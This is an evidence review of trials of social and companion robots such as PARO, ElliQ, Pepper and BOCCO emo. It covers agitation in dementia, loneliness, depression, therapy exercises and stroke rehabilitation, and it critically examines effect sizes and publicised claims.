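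Many older hospital patients become agitated through delirium, a sudden confusion that illness or surgery can cause and that often clears as they recover. *The Use of PARO to Decrease Agitation in Persons With Dementia* (2018), a trial registration, describes a demanding comparison for patients with dementia or delirium. One group spends an hour with PARO on each of two consecutive days, while the other has a researcher sitting in the room for the same amount of time.

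Cacchione's hospital trial had 45 patients in one group and 42 in the other. Even a marked fall in agitation from the first hour to the last in the PARO group would be weak evidence that the robotic seal helped, because the other patients were also recovering and had company. Agitation would have to fall further with the seal than with human company. With 87 patients, the trial can estimate that difference only to within about 0.42 either way in units of g, so it could not reliably detect a small advantage for PARO.

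### Petersen's trial and the cheaper pets

Petersen's trial in the United States gave 35 people with mild to moderate dementia 20 minutes with PARO three times a week for 12 weeks. The only comparison group was 26 people who received standard care. The summary table in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) lists a lower pulse rate and less use of medication, but it also puts anxiety and depression under the heading "Increase", as though they got worse. This is probably a matter of wording, because Moyle and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that PARO may help with anxiety and stress, and its anxiety scores are included in a pooled result that favours the robots.

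Bradwell's British trial tested Joy for All cats and dogs, which are much simpler than PARO. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, a meta-analysis by Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), lists 26 people in the pet group and 37 in the comparison group, with about 516 hours of contact with the pets over four months. Neuropsychiatric symptoms fell in the homes with pets and rose in the homes without them. The result is encouraging for a cheap device, but the only comparison was usual care, and the staff who rated symptoms could see the pets. A third group given ordinary stuffed cats would have been useful.

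### Does the severity of dementia change the response?

Severity seems to change how people respond in the session, though the evidence on whether it changes the benefit is confusing.

Jøranson, Pedersen and colleagues (2016), in *Group activity with Paro in nursing homes*, filmed 30 of the Norwegian residents in their groups of five or six. People with mild to moderate dementia spent more of the session watching PARO than people with severe dementia, who spent more of it looking at other things. Overall, smiles and laughter towards other participants increased between the second and the tenth week, while conversation with PARO on the lap decreased. This fits the idea that a robot can start contact between people. The one-to-one sessions filmed by Takayanagi and colleagues did not support that idea, but the Norwegian residents had a nurse and several neighbours in the room to interact with.

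Yet in the same Norwegian project, the residents with severe dementia were the ones who seemed to benefit. The review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that their quality of life stayed stable and that they used less psychotropic medication (drugs that act on mood or behaviour). Because dementia gets steadily worse, staying stable can be a benefit. But this result comes from a subgroup of a small trial, and the study in the Spanish nursing home, where four in five residents were in the two most severe stages, found no such benefit.

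Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, analysed the results for the 138 Australian residents who had received the working PARO. Those with milder cognitive impairment showed more pleasure at week 10, and those who had been less agitated at the start engaged with the seal more. Jones and colleagues recommend reserving PARO for people with low to moderate agitation.

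The recommendation goes further than the data support. Each predictor or pair of predictors explained only 3% to 8% of the variation between residents, so a nurse could not use them to predict who will enjoy the seal. The strongest finding was that residents who were severely agitated at the start were still the most agitated at week 10, which accounted for 82% of the variation in the staff ratings. That would probably be true without the seal. Jones and colleagues analysed only the PARO group. To show that severely agitated people benefit less, they would have had to compare them with equally agitated people who had no robot. Once a home owns a seal, offering it to a resident and watching what happens costs little and is a better guide than a test score.

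### Memory and mild cognitive impairment

Trials have not shown that robots improve memory or thinking in people with dementia. Fan and colleagues pooled five papers and found an effect size of 0.09, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.26. In one of those trials, people played shiritori, a Japanese word-chain game, with a talking robot for ten minutes three times a week. The trial analysed 14 people who played and 8 who did not.

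Training might do more for people with mild cognitive impairment, whose memory or thinking has declined more than is normal for their age but who still manage daily life independently. Some of them go on to develop dementia. Robots for this group usually lead exercises. A Korean trial of one such robot, Sil-Bot, divided 135 people into three equal groups, which received cognitive training with the robot, conventional training or no training. Both trained groups improved on memory and on planning and attention, and the robot group also improved on general cognition. But a significant improvement in only one group doesn't show that its training worked better. The case for buying the robot depends on a direct comparison between the two kinds of training.

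Other trials are smaller or involve people with more advanced cognitive decline. Lim and Oh's 2025 trial of a robot called PIO had 66 participants. With two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.48 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the trial could miss an effect smaller than moderate. For a Taiwanese trial of group PARO sessions with 118 people, the figure would be about 0.36. Its participants came from four day care centres and already had mild dementia. The trial measured finger tapping, heart rate variability, loneliness and wellbeing as well as performance on a standard cognitive test, and faster finger tapping would not mean that memory had improved.

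Reviews also mix mild cognitive impairment with dementia. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* is titled as a review of mild cognitive impairment, but it includes the Spanish nursing-home trial and the comparison of PARO with a stuffed lion, both in people with dementia. No trial described here followed people long enough to show whether robot training delays dementia, which is what most people with mild cognitive impairment would want to know.

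### What the pooled results add

Fan and colleagues gathered 15 papers on nine randomised trials, published up to February 2024. This table gives their pooled results, with signs reversed where necessary so that positive numbers favour the robot.

| Outcome | Papers pooled | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 4 | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.56) |
| Depression | 5 | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.54) |
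| Neuropsychiatric symptoms overall | 5 | 0.09 (−0.16 to 0.35) |

A pooled analysis of three papers showed no effect on quality of life either. Anxiety improved by 1.93 points (0.72 to 3.13), but this estimate comes from two trials with 102 people in total.

The agitation result is less solid than the close agreement among the four trials (I² = 0%) suggests. One of the four is the Australian trial, in which Moyle and colleagues found no significant effect on the staff questionnaire. The raw change scores in that trial cover only 67 of the 138 residents with PARO and 72 of the 137 under usual care. Among these residents, agitation fell by 2.66 points with PARO and rose by 1.22 without it, a difference of about g = 0.49. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for clustering. Fan and colleagues worked from changes since baseline, so their figure is probably closer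 to the raw difference than to the adjusted one.

Lu and colleagues had earlier found almost the same figure for agitation, 0.37, but all three of their trials are also in the newer analysis, so their result is not independent confirmation. Fan and colleagues also included only comparisons with standard care, which excludes comparisons with a switched-off seal, the most demanding test of PARO so far.

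They also suggest that longer programmes work better, because depression improved in trials lasting 12 weeks (0.68) but not in shorter ones. However, the longer and shorter trials also differed in country, staff and severity of dementia, and nobody randomised people to a long or a short programme. The idea is reasonable to test, but it isn't a good reason to extend a contract.

*From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (Romeo, Conti and Di Nuovo, December 2025), an umbrella review of 16 systematic reviews, found consistent gains in emotional response and social interaction (p = 0.007). Results for cognition, anxiety, agitation, depression and quality of life were mixed or not significant, and the review found no benefit for neuropsychiatric symptoms.

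Because the reviews reported their results so differently, Romeo and colleagues counted how many effects favoured the robots and tested whether the count was higher than chance would produce. This method gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one and ignores the quality of the study behind it. It also treats the effects as independent, but reviews of so small a field draw on many of the same trials, so the p value is too low. The count doesn't measure how much happier anyone was. The direction of the effects is still believable, because it matches what the Australian videos showed. A later section covers Kim and Jeon's 2026 pooled analysis, which includes health conditions beyond dementia.

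### Why a resident can enjoy the seal and stay agitated

The difference between the engagement and symptom results comes mostly from when researchers measure each. The Australian videos recorded residents while they had PARO in their laps. The staff questionnaire covered the previous two weeks, in which a resident had the seal for six sessions totalling 90 minutes, less than 0.5% of the time. Even if PARO calmed someone completely during every session, the score would hardly change unless the calm lasted into the evening.

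There is little sign that the effect lasts. PARO, a robotic seal, responds to touch, but it can't detect that someone is in pain, needs the toilet or is frightened of a noisy neighbour. Moyle and colleagues suggest that some agitation comes from needs like these, which would persist or return after the robot was taken away.

The measures also differ in what they capture. Visual engagement rises when a resident turns to watch a moving, squealing object, whether she is delighted or merely curious, so a robot scores higher on it almost automatically. Pleasure is a better sign of wellbeing, and there the robot's advantage over the switched-off seal was mostly gone after the first week. Symptom questionnaires are less sensitive because they depend on busy staff remembering the past two weeks, so a small real benefit may not show up.

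A small New Zealand trial, with 24 people in its day care analysis, showed the same split. Lu and colleagues report more facial expression and more talking to staff, but no main effect on agitation or overall neuropsychiatric symptoms.

A pleasant quarter of an hour still has value for someone with advanced dementia, who may have few of them. Moyle and colleagues advise against replacing staff time with PARO, and suggest bringing it out when staff are unavoidably busy or when a resident needs comfort. If the benefit lasts only as long as the session, care homes should offer the robot when a resident is lonely or restless, since a fixed slot three afternoons a week will often miss those times.

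## Do robots reduce loneliness, depression or anxiety?

Older people without dementia can usually say how they feel, so trials with them do not have to rely on nurses' ratings or coded video. Loneliness is the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they need in number or quality. It differs from social isolation, which is an objective lack of contact with other people. Someone can be lonely in a crowded care home, or live alone and see few people without being lonely.

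Most researchers measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 questions, each with four possible answers from "never" to "always". Total scores run from 20 to 80, and lonelier people score higher. Shorter versions have eight or three questions. Trials with older people mostly measure depression with the short form of the Geriatric Depression Scale, a questionnaire about mood. Both scales depend on the person's own answers.

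### A seal, a dog and Pepper in care homes

In Robinson's 2013 trial in New Zealand, rest-home and hospital residents spent an hour with PARO, the robotic seal, two afternoons a week for 12 weeks. Lu and colleagues list 17 people in the PARO group and 17 in a comparison group that had crafts, films or bingo. Loneliness fell more with PARO. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) used this result to plan a new trial and put the difference at 7 points on the UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10, which is an effect size of about 0.7. With groups this small, the confidence interval extends about 0.67 either side, so the true benefit could be anything from almost nothing to very large.

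This is not strictly a trial of people without dementia either, because 48% of the participants had cognitive impairment on a short mental test.

Banks's trial compared a robotic dog, AIBO, with a real dog and with usual care among care-home residents who did not have dementia. Loneliness fell more with AIBO than with usual care, and by about as much as with the real dog, according to *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*. A robotic dog may be as good as a real one, or the regular visits may have helped regardless of which dog the visitor brought.

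The same review pooled Robinson's and Banks's trials and found an effect size of 0.51, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.24. Each trial was significant by itself, but the pooled result was not. This can happen because a pooled estimate has to allow for differences between care homes, and two small trials give little information about how big those differences are.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, the wheeled humanoid robot, in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. It excluded residents with marked memory problems. Pepper ran without a hidden operator in each resident's own room, in six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. Residents could talk with it, play games, listen to music or call relatives. One group had a Pepper loaded with knowledge of the resident's own culture (English, Indian or Japanese). A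 second group had a Pepper that guessed instead, so it might ask an English resident about sumo wrestling. The third group had usual care.

Loneliness improved slightly more with the robots than with usual care, but the difference was not significant. Emotional wellbeing, one of eight parts of a general health questionnaire, improved significantly with the culturally informed robot (p = 0.019). However, the researchers planned four comparisons between groups for each part, making 32 tests, and one or two of these would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

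Only 33 residents finished the trial, or about 11 per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on loneliness. The trial also lasted only two weeks, a short time for loneliness to change. Of 99 eligible residents, 45 agreed to take part and 35 started. The most common reason for refusing the three hours with a robot was tiredness. Even a clear benefit would have applied only to the third of eligible residents who started.

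### People who live alone

The best evidence on people living alone at home comes from Murayama and Takase's trial in and around Tokyo. They recruited 73 people aged 65 or over who scored as lonely on the three-question scale. They randomly assigned participants either to receive BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks or to join a waiting list. The average age was 82, and 64 of the 68 people who finished were women.

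Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and by 0.6 in the waiting group, a difference of 3.1 (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). The effect size is about 0.3, using the standard deviation of 10 that the researchers assumed. The difference was less than half the 7 points that they considered meaningful and had designed the trial around. General wellbeing also improved, by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale (0.1 to 3.7). Depression did not change significantly, and neither did how often people saw or phoned friends and family. The robot seems to have helped by providing company, without increasing users' contact with people they already knew.

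But when a participant spoke to BOCCO emo, a trained operator received the message and wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and participants exchanged messages with the robot 5.5 times a day on average. Relatives could also send messages through it. The trial therefore compared a staffed message service, delivered through a robot, with no service at all. The same messages sent by telephone might have produced some or all of the benefit.

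*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (2026) reports that the waiting group received the robot after the fourth week. This was fair to them, but it left no comparison group from then on, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit lasted.

Letting a language model write the replies could make such a service cheaper. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a companion robot of this kind that researchers showed to 17 older people in London and 8 patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. Participants liked the idea of company but complained of delays, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation. A later version running on GPT-4o replied faster and felt more natural, yet ratings of companionship hardly changed. Newer models converse better than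 GPT-4o, but this result suggests that smoother conversation may not make a robot better company.

Zhang and Qin also report a larger, two-month controlled study of 60 older people living alone, 30 with a care robot and 30 without. Loneliness, social isolation and depression all improved significantly more in the robot group, and in interviews users mentioned emotional companionship and getting back into a routine. This is the most favourable result for a robot in people's own homes. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers assigned people to the groups, and Zhang and Qin do not say whether they did so at random. They also do not give the size of the effects.

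Other home studies had no comparison group. In one, a pilot of LOVOT, a soft wheeled robot designed for cuddling, fifteen single older people reported less loneliness and better quality of life after repeated sessions. In *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, an interview study from Singapore, people living with LOVOT described similar benefits. All the interviewees were women, and the researchers thought the robot might do too little for more active people.

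Hyodol is a soft 20-inch doll from South Korea, made to resemble a grandchild. According to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, it reacts when the user pets it or holds its hand, gives reminders about meals and medication, and plays songs and quizzes. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (2026) cites research in which Hyodol users became less depressed. Zhang and Qin describe an analysis that sorted users into three types by how they used the doll. Loneliness and depression fell in some types, but not significantly.

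Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of intervention using an emotional recognition coaching companion robot*, gave a robot to 186 older people in Korea receiving welfare services because of depression or isolation. Their depression scores had improved three months later. The study ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when community care was very limited, so some people may have felt better because ordinary life was returning. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement this explains.

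A study can also find no benefit because its participants were not lonely at the start. Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults’ Acceptance of Robot Companions*, gave a Joy for All robotic pet to 19 people in independent and assisted living and followed them for six months. Loneliness and depression did not fall, but both were already low, so there was little room for improvement. If a study recruits only lonely people, some will be at a low point and will recover anyway, which can make the robot seem to help. Murayama and Takase's waiting group suggests that this effect can be small over four weeks (0.6 points), but it could be larger over several months.

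### The ElliQ survey

ElliQ, a lamp-like companion robot, has far more users than most robots in these trials, and its maker and its public sponsors report very good results. Fortune (2023) interviewed Elicati, a New Yorker who had lost her husband of 65 years the previous November. She wondered whether she "could have made it" through the following months without the robot. Her account is believable and counts as some evidence, but grief often eases over months, and she cannot know how she would have felt without ElliQ.

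A survey of many users does not solve this problem by itself. For example, in a survey that Broadbent and colleagues report, 173 of the 278 users approached answered, and 80% of those who answered agreed that the robot's company eased their loneliness. That is about 138 people, or half of those approached.

The true figure for all 278 is between 50%, if none of the 105 non-responders felt less lonely, and 87%, if all of them did. It is probably below 80%, because the non-responders had used the robot on fewer days than those who answered and so were probably less keen on it. The survey also covered only people with at least 30 days of use, so it left out anyone who gave up in the first month.

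The wording of the question also matters, because "less lonely when the robot was with them" describes a feeling in the robot's presence, much like the pleasure that residents with dementia showed while they had PARO in their laps. A person could agree and still be as lonely overall as before. Users also had to judge what caused a change, whereas on the UCLA scale they report how lonely they are now, and researchers compare scores from two dates. Broadbent and colleagues did not measure loneliness before the robot arrived and had no comparison group.

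The survey's respondents had been registered with ElliQ for more than nine months on average and had used it for about seven, longer than any of the trials above lasted. For this group, at least, the robot's appeal was more than novelty. Only 56% said it helped them connect with other people, so users were not simply agreeing with every favourable statement. Like the participants in the Tokyo trial, they seem to have valued the robot mostly for its own company.

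Some of the survey's authors work for ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics. They acknowledge the study's weaknesses, however, and call for randomised trials and a follow-up of the people who did not answer.

### New York's 95%

A higher figure has had more publicity. In August 2023 the New York State Office for the Aging and Intuition Robotics, citing unpublished data, announced "a 95% reduction in loneliness" in a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers. The International Council on Active Aging, a trade body, repeated the claim in *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), as did a local newspaper, The Altamont Enterprise, in *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly*.

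Taken literally, the claim implies an extraordinary improvement. Someone who scored 50 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale would have to drop to about 21.5, and the lowest possible score is 20. By comparison, Murayama and Takase's robot, which had human operators on duty day and night, produced a difference of 3.1 points.

Intuition Robotics' *In the news* (2024) discusses the meaning of the 95% figure but reports data on use, which do not measure loneliness. Use was heavy. Users in New York interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, and three quarters of those interactions related to wellbeing.

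*The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (Grover and Burt, 2026), an announcement from the University of Texas Medical Branch, gives a clearer explanation. It attributes to the company the statement that 95% of participants "reported decreased loneliness". The 95% is therefore almost certainly the share of people who said they felt less lonely, by any amount. It does not show how much less lonely they were, because a person who became slightly less lonely counts the same as one who stopped being lonely.

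The figure also covers far fewer than 800 people. Broadbent and colleagues state that it came from 107 users who had had ElliQ for at least 30 days, some of whom were also in the survey of 173, so about 102 people reported feeling less lonely. The "more than 800" seems to have been the planned size of the programme, because Fortune reported the following month that just over 300 of a planned 834 New Yorkers had received a robot.

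While more than 500 people were still waiting for a robot, the state could have tested its effect on loneliness by randomizing the order of delivery and giving everyone the UCLA questionnaire at the same times. The people waiting would have been a comparison group, as in Tokyo, and everyone would still have received a robot. The results would have been valuable to the public agencies that pay for ElliQ. The section on staff time and money covers their spending.

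The University of Texas Medical Branch began recruiting in October 2026 for an eight-week study of ElliQ in the homes of people aged 65 and over. The study mainly examines how people use the robot and what about it does not fit into their day. It may explain why some users stop, but Grover and Burt describe no comparison group, so it is unlikely to establish whether ElliQ reduces loneliness.

### What a pooled analysis from 2026 adds

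Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled eight randomised trials with 611 people. With signs reversed so that positive numbers favour the technology, the effect size was 0.25 (0.02 to 0.48) for depression, from seven trials, and 0.67 (−1.23 to 2.57) for loneliness, from three. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for depression and low for loneliness.

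It would be easy to conclude that robots help with depression but not with loneliness. The list of trials does not support that.

| What people received | People | Who they were | Outcome pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program for cognitive training | 142 | Healthy older adults | Depression |
| Training with Sil-Bot, a humanoid robot | 135 | Mild cognitive impairment | Depression |
| PARO in groups | 118 | Mild dementia | Depression and loneliness |
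| Sessions with PIO, a social robot | 66 | Mild to moderate dementia | Depression |
| Voice assistant | 50 | People living alone with chronic pain | Depression and loneliness |
| PARO, one to one | 43 | Dementia and chronic pain | Depression |
| PARO at day care and at home | 24 | Dementia | Depression |
| Pepper in care homes (the CARESSES trial) | 33 | Residents without marked memory problems | Loneliness |

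The computer program and the voice assistant in the depression analysis are not robots. All the other trials were with people who had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, so the analysis contains no trial of a robot for depression in older people without cognitive problems. Under GRADE this is indirectness, and the certainty of the result should be rated lower than moderate for that group.

According to Zhang and Qin, both groups in the voice-assistant trial used a voice assistant twice a day, one of them with an enhanced routine. The trial therefore cannot show whether either version is better than nothing.

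For loneliness, the interval runs from great harm to an implausibly large benefit, so the analysis gives almost no information. The three trials' results also varied widely (I² = 89%), which is unsurprising because one tested Pepper, one tested PARO with people who had dementia, and one compared two voice-assistant routines. Gou and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support an effect on loneliness, but the analysis is too imprecise to count against one either.

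Their search probably missed relevant trials, because the search terms they list include "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot" but not "robot". Robinson's and Banks's trials are absent, as is the Tokyo trial, which came out three weeks before the search ended. All three found less loneliness in the robot group, and the CARESSES result leaned the same way. Together, these results make a small benefit from regular sessions or daily contact with a robot more likely than no benefit. They don't show whether a visitor or a phone call would work as well, because only Robinson's comparison group is recorded as having another activity.

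Gou and colleagues also split the depression trials by purpose. Programmes that trained memory and thinking had an effect of 0.40 (0.19 to 0.62), and those that offered companionship had an effect of 0.07 (−0.33 to 0.47). The companionship interval includes 0.40, so companionship may work just as well. The largest cognitive trial tested the computer program. The groups also differed in other ways. Sil-Bot and PIO led sessions of 50 or 60 minutes twice a week, and a regular class may lift someone's mood whatever it teaches.

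To explain the difference, Gou and colleagues cite evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works for depression in later life. But CBT teaches people to notice and test the thoughts that keep them anxious or depressed, while cognitive training exercises memory and attention. The pooled trials do not show whether a robot could deliver CBT to older people.

### Robots that lead therapy exercises

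There is a good argument for using robots to guide people through therapy exercises. Patil and Braun (2024), in *Interventions for loneliness in older adults*, examined 19 reviews covering 101 studies and found that psychological therapies, contact with animals and skill-building tended to work better than programmes that just brought people together. Only 8% of the studies had a minimal risk of bias, so the ranking is rough. But a robot that guides someone through a proven exercise has a clearer task than one that keeps them company. Much of cognitive behavioural therapy is homework that people do between sessions and often neglect, and a robot could help with it.

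So far, researchers have tried this mainly with university students. In the most informative study, described earlier, a robot that led daily CBT exercises at home did better than a chatbot or a worksheet, though Fu and colleagues do not report by how much. The worksheet is a useful comparison because it is what many patients get now and costs almost nothing.

Fu and colleagues also mention Bodala's study, which compared a robotic mindfulness coach with a human one over several sessions. Both led to positive outcomes, but participants rated the human higher. A hidden person controlled the robot, so the results reflect human judgement as well as the robot's body and voice, and an autonomous robot might do worse.

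A larger study by Kian and colleagues had no comparison group. They invited 103 students with at least mild anxiety to a laboratory for one session of about 90 minutes with Blossom, the small tabletop robot. Each student typed messages to a language model about worry or unhelpful thoughts, and the robot spoke the replies. The students then did two physical exercises, chosen from paced breathing, muscle relaxation and a technique that directs attention to the surroundings. They rated their stress and mood before the first exercise and after each one.

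Stress fell by 1.40 standard deviations over the session, and anxiety by 1.25. These are changes within a single group, so they are not comparable with the effect sizes of 0.2 or 0.3 elsewhere in this section. Students who arrive tense at an unfamiliar laboratory relax as the session goes on, and slow breathing calms people without a robot. Kian and colleagues say they cannot attribute the change to the exercises or the robot, and that a future study should include people who use only the website.

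They then lent the robot to four students for six weeks, with four exercises a week, to test whether the equipment worked at home. They report no change in symptoms. All four students ran into technical faults, such as sessions that failed to save. One said she mostly looked at the laptop while typing her answers, so she was unsure whether she was talking to the robot or a web page. That weakens the case for including a robot, though a later version accepts speech.

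The gratitude study by Fu and colleagues shows that a before-and-after score can mean little. Eleven students spent about 15 minutes telling a robot, which used an OpenAI speech model, about two things they were grateful for and two achievements. Their gratitude scores rose from 5.49 to 5.86 out of 7, and their satisfaction with life rose from 4.24 to 4.86. One student felt heard by the robot but not understood. The students' lives had not changed in that time, so the increase in satisfaction must reflect a passing good mood, a wish to be polite, or both. Fu and colleagues suggest a novelty effect and do not claim a lasting benefit.

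For adults with a diagnosed mental illness, the evidence is thinner still. Guemghar and colleagues (2022), in *Social Robot Interventions in Mental Health Care*, found 30 studies in hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities, but judged the methods weak and the range of conditions too narrow to generalise from. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Tailored Intervention Program Using Humanoid AI Mini-Robot for Older Adults with Depression*, recruited people specifically because they were depressed. Eight did daily stretching and music with a small humanoid robot for ten weeks, while ten others had routine case management. With only 18 people, the margin of error for g is about 0.9 either way, so the study could detect only a very large effect.

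Kian and colleagues excluded students at moderate or high risk of suicide from both studies and referred them to mental health services. This was the right decision because a language model can produce unsafe replies, but it means the results apply to mildly or moderately anxious students who volunteered, not to the people for whom an unsafe reply would be most dangerous.

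## Do robots help people move, recover or bear pain?

Most physiotherapy patients have to do many of their exercises without a therapist beside them. For some of that time, a robot could coach them by demonstrating exercises, counting repetitions, watching, correcting and encouraging. Stroke coaching was the field's founding example. *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* (Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues, 2007) describes a pilot of a mobile robot that monitored how patients used their arms and reminded them to follow their exercise programme.

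In Feingold-Polak's stroke trial in Israel, the wheeled humanoid robot Pepper set patients games with household objects, such as putting cups in order or taking keys out of a wallet. The patient reached for, grasped and placed the objects, then pressed a button on the table to show that the round was over. Pepper responded aloud and on its screen. Each patient did about 15 sessions over five to seven weeks.

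Other robots use their bodies more. During walking therapy, NAO, a small humanoid robot, has bowed to show a patient the correct spinal posture. It has also asked a heart patient to rate how hard the exercise felt, and warned when the patient's heart rate rose too high. Physiotherapists usually stayed to set up the exercises, deal with faults or physically support patients who needed it.

### What researchers have measured

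*Use of Socially Assistive Robots in Physiotherapy* (2025), a review by researchers at Monash University in Australia, found only 13 studies published up to November 2023 in which patients did physiotherapy with a socially assistive robot. Only about 146 of the 226 participants were patients, as 75 were healthy children and five were parents. Nine of the studies had ten participants or fewer.

Seven of the 13 studies measured whether people liked the robot, found it easy to use or felt motivated, but reported nothing about health, performance or function. The answers were mostly favourable. Ten of the 13 did not explain how much of the robot's behaviour a person controlled, so some of these robots may have had a hidden operator.

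The review counts five studies with a control group, but one of them did not compare the robot with anything else. Its two groups were children with different spinal cord injuries, and both trained with NAO. The table gives the main comparisons between a robot and something else.

| Compared with | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional therapy of the same length | 8 children with cerebral palsy or a birth injury to the nerves of the arm | Slightly better arm movement with NAO, no improvement with conventional therapy |
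| A walking session without NAO | 4 adults with a stroke, a spinal cord injury or Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disease) | Patients and therapists liked having NAO there, after one session of each kind |
| A computer | 24 adults after a stroke | Patients accepted the robot; no results for arm function |
| A control group | 27 adults with low back pain | Pain and disability no worse with the robot, but use of it declined |
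| A tablet or an exercise video | None of the 13 studies | – |

The comparison with conventional therapy is the most favourable to robots, but it involved only eight children in two groups, so one child having a good month could have produced the difference. Feingold-Polak's trial compared Pepper with a computer over enough sessions to test whether Pepper's body helps patients recover, but the paper in the review covers only satisfaction and technical problems.

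### Do people exercise more with a robot?

Adherence means doing the exercise a therapist prescribed, as often as prescribed. A robot coach should change this outcome most directly, because better movement and function depend on it.

Blanchard's trial in France, the back-pain study in the table, is the most direct test. Poppy, an open-source humanoid robot, led 15 adults through stretching for half an hour, five days a week for three weeks, and the researchers recorded how many movements they made. Participants did less as the weeks went on, and they missed some sessions because of faults in the system. Blanchard's team concluded that the robot was not yet ready for use in rehabilitation. Fifteen sessions is a short course for a long-term condition, so the decline is discouraging.

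In a Belgian study, Meyns had 89 children, 14 of them in hospital with cancer or a related illness, do short sets of exercises under four conditions. A robot instructor raised their initial motivation, but so did music, which suggests that a robot's early appeal is easy to match.

The evidence in cardiac rehabilitation comes from one patient in Colombia who was recovering from a heart attack. Irfan followed the patient through 35 treadmill sessions over 18 weeks. The NAO robot ran without an operator, used the patient's name and monitored heart rate and effort. The patient's fitness improved, as it normally would after 18 weeks of treadmill exercise. Irfan suggests that the personalised robot may have helped the patient keep attending, but a single case is not enough to show this.

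### Neglect after a stroke

After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some patients stop noticing the left side of space, although they can still see. They may eat only the food on the right half of their plate or wash only the right side of their body. This condition, called neglect, slows the rest of rehabilitation, and therapists treat it by repeatedly drawing the patient's attention to the left.

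Karner (2020) tested PARO, the robotic seal, as a treatment for hemispatial neglect in a German doctoral thesis, *Effekte einer robotergestützten Intervention mit PARO beim Hemineglect*. Karner randomly assigned 47 patients to spend six sessions over two weeks either with PARO or listening to someone read aloud. Each PARO session lasted 30 minutes, including the tests, and the patient had to grasp the seal, which lay on the neglected side (Singh and Leff, 2023, *Advances in the Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Inattention*).

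The main test counted how many cats a patient could find and cross out on a page. Karner analysed 39 patients who had had strokes about seven weeks earlier on average. Two weeks after the last session, patients in the PARO group found 7.9 more cats than at the start, and those in the reading group found 3.3 more. The assessors did not know which group a patient was in, which is rare in this field. Kim and Jeon convert the result to an effect size of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.46 to 1.81).

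This is a large effect, but its size depends on how it is calculated. The figure of 1.13 is the difference between the two groups' gains, divided by how much gains varied from person to person. The PARO group rose from 8.9 cats to 16.7, and the other group from 10.6 to 13.9. Comparing the final scores alone gives about 0.4. Comparing gains allows for the PARO group's lower start, but a group that starts lower by chance tends to catch up a little anyway, so the true effect is probably between the two figures. Singh and Leff give 0.70 at the end of treatment and 0.99 two weeks later.

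The benefit did not extend to most daily activities. Self-care and mobility improved about as much with PARO as with reading (5.5 points against 5.1 for self-care, 2.8 against 2.9 for mobility). Only the cognitive score on the same scale improved more with PARO (2.9 points against 1.2). On a second test of neglect, in which patients mark the middle of a line, the groups did not differ significantly over the four weeks. Karner attributes this to the line test being less sensitive, since it missed neglect in 14 of 35 patients in an earlier study.

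Neglect often fades by itself in the first three months, and Karner says this could explain the improvement. With only 21 patients in one group and 18 in the other, random assignment may not have spread this recovery evenly.

The comparison is a bigger limitation, because being read to gives a patient the same amount of company but nothing to look at or reach for on the left. A plush seal or a cup of tea might also have drawn patients' attention there. Singh and Leff report an effect of 0.85 on a similar crossing-out test when nine patients listened to their favourite music with sound cues that directed their attention in space, compared with the same music without cues. Music with such cues can be played through headphones, which cost much less than PARO.

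A humanoid robot can also lead the exercises that a therapist would normally give to patients with neglect. Bundea and Forbrig, in *Constructing a neurovisual therapy for with a social robot*, describe a robot that guides and cues patients as they follow moving patterns, shift their gaze and search a scene.

The E-BRAiN trial compares a robot with ordinary therapy, a comparison missing elsewhere. According to the registry entry, Veeva's *evidence based robot assistant in neurorehabilitation*, each stroke patient gets two weeks of therapy with a humanoid robot and two weeks of conventional therapy, in random order. MedPath's *evidence based robot assistant neurorehabilitation* lists the trial as recruiting, with a target of 40 patients. The patients have neglect, mild arm weakness or more severe arm weakness, so there may be only about 13 with each problem. Whatever they relearn in the first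 two weeks will carry over into the next two, which makes a difference between the therapies harder to detect.

### Chronic pain

Geva and colleagues found that stroking PARO lowered healthy young adults' ratings of brief heat pain, but chronic pain lasts for months and often has a physical cause that remains after the session. The best-known trial is Pu's Australian pilot, in which 43 care-home residents with dementia and chronic pain received either usual care or half an hour of one-to-one time with PARO each weekday for six weeks. Observers recorded less pain in the PARO group, and those residents needed less of the medication that staff give only on request. Care staff's pain ratings did not differ between the groups.

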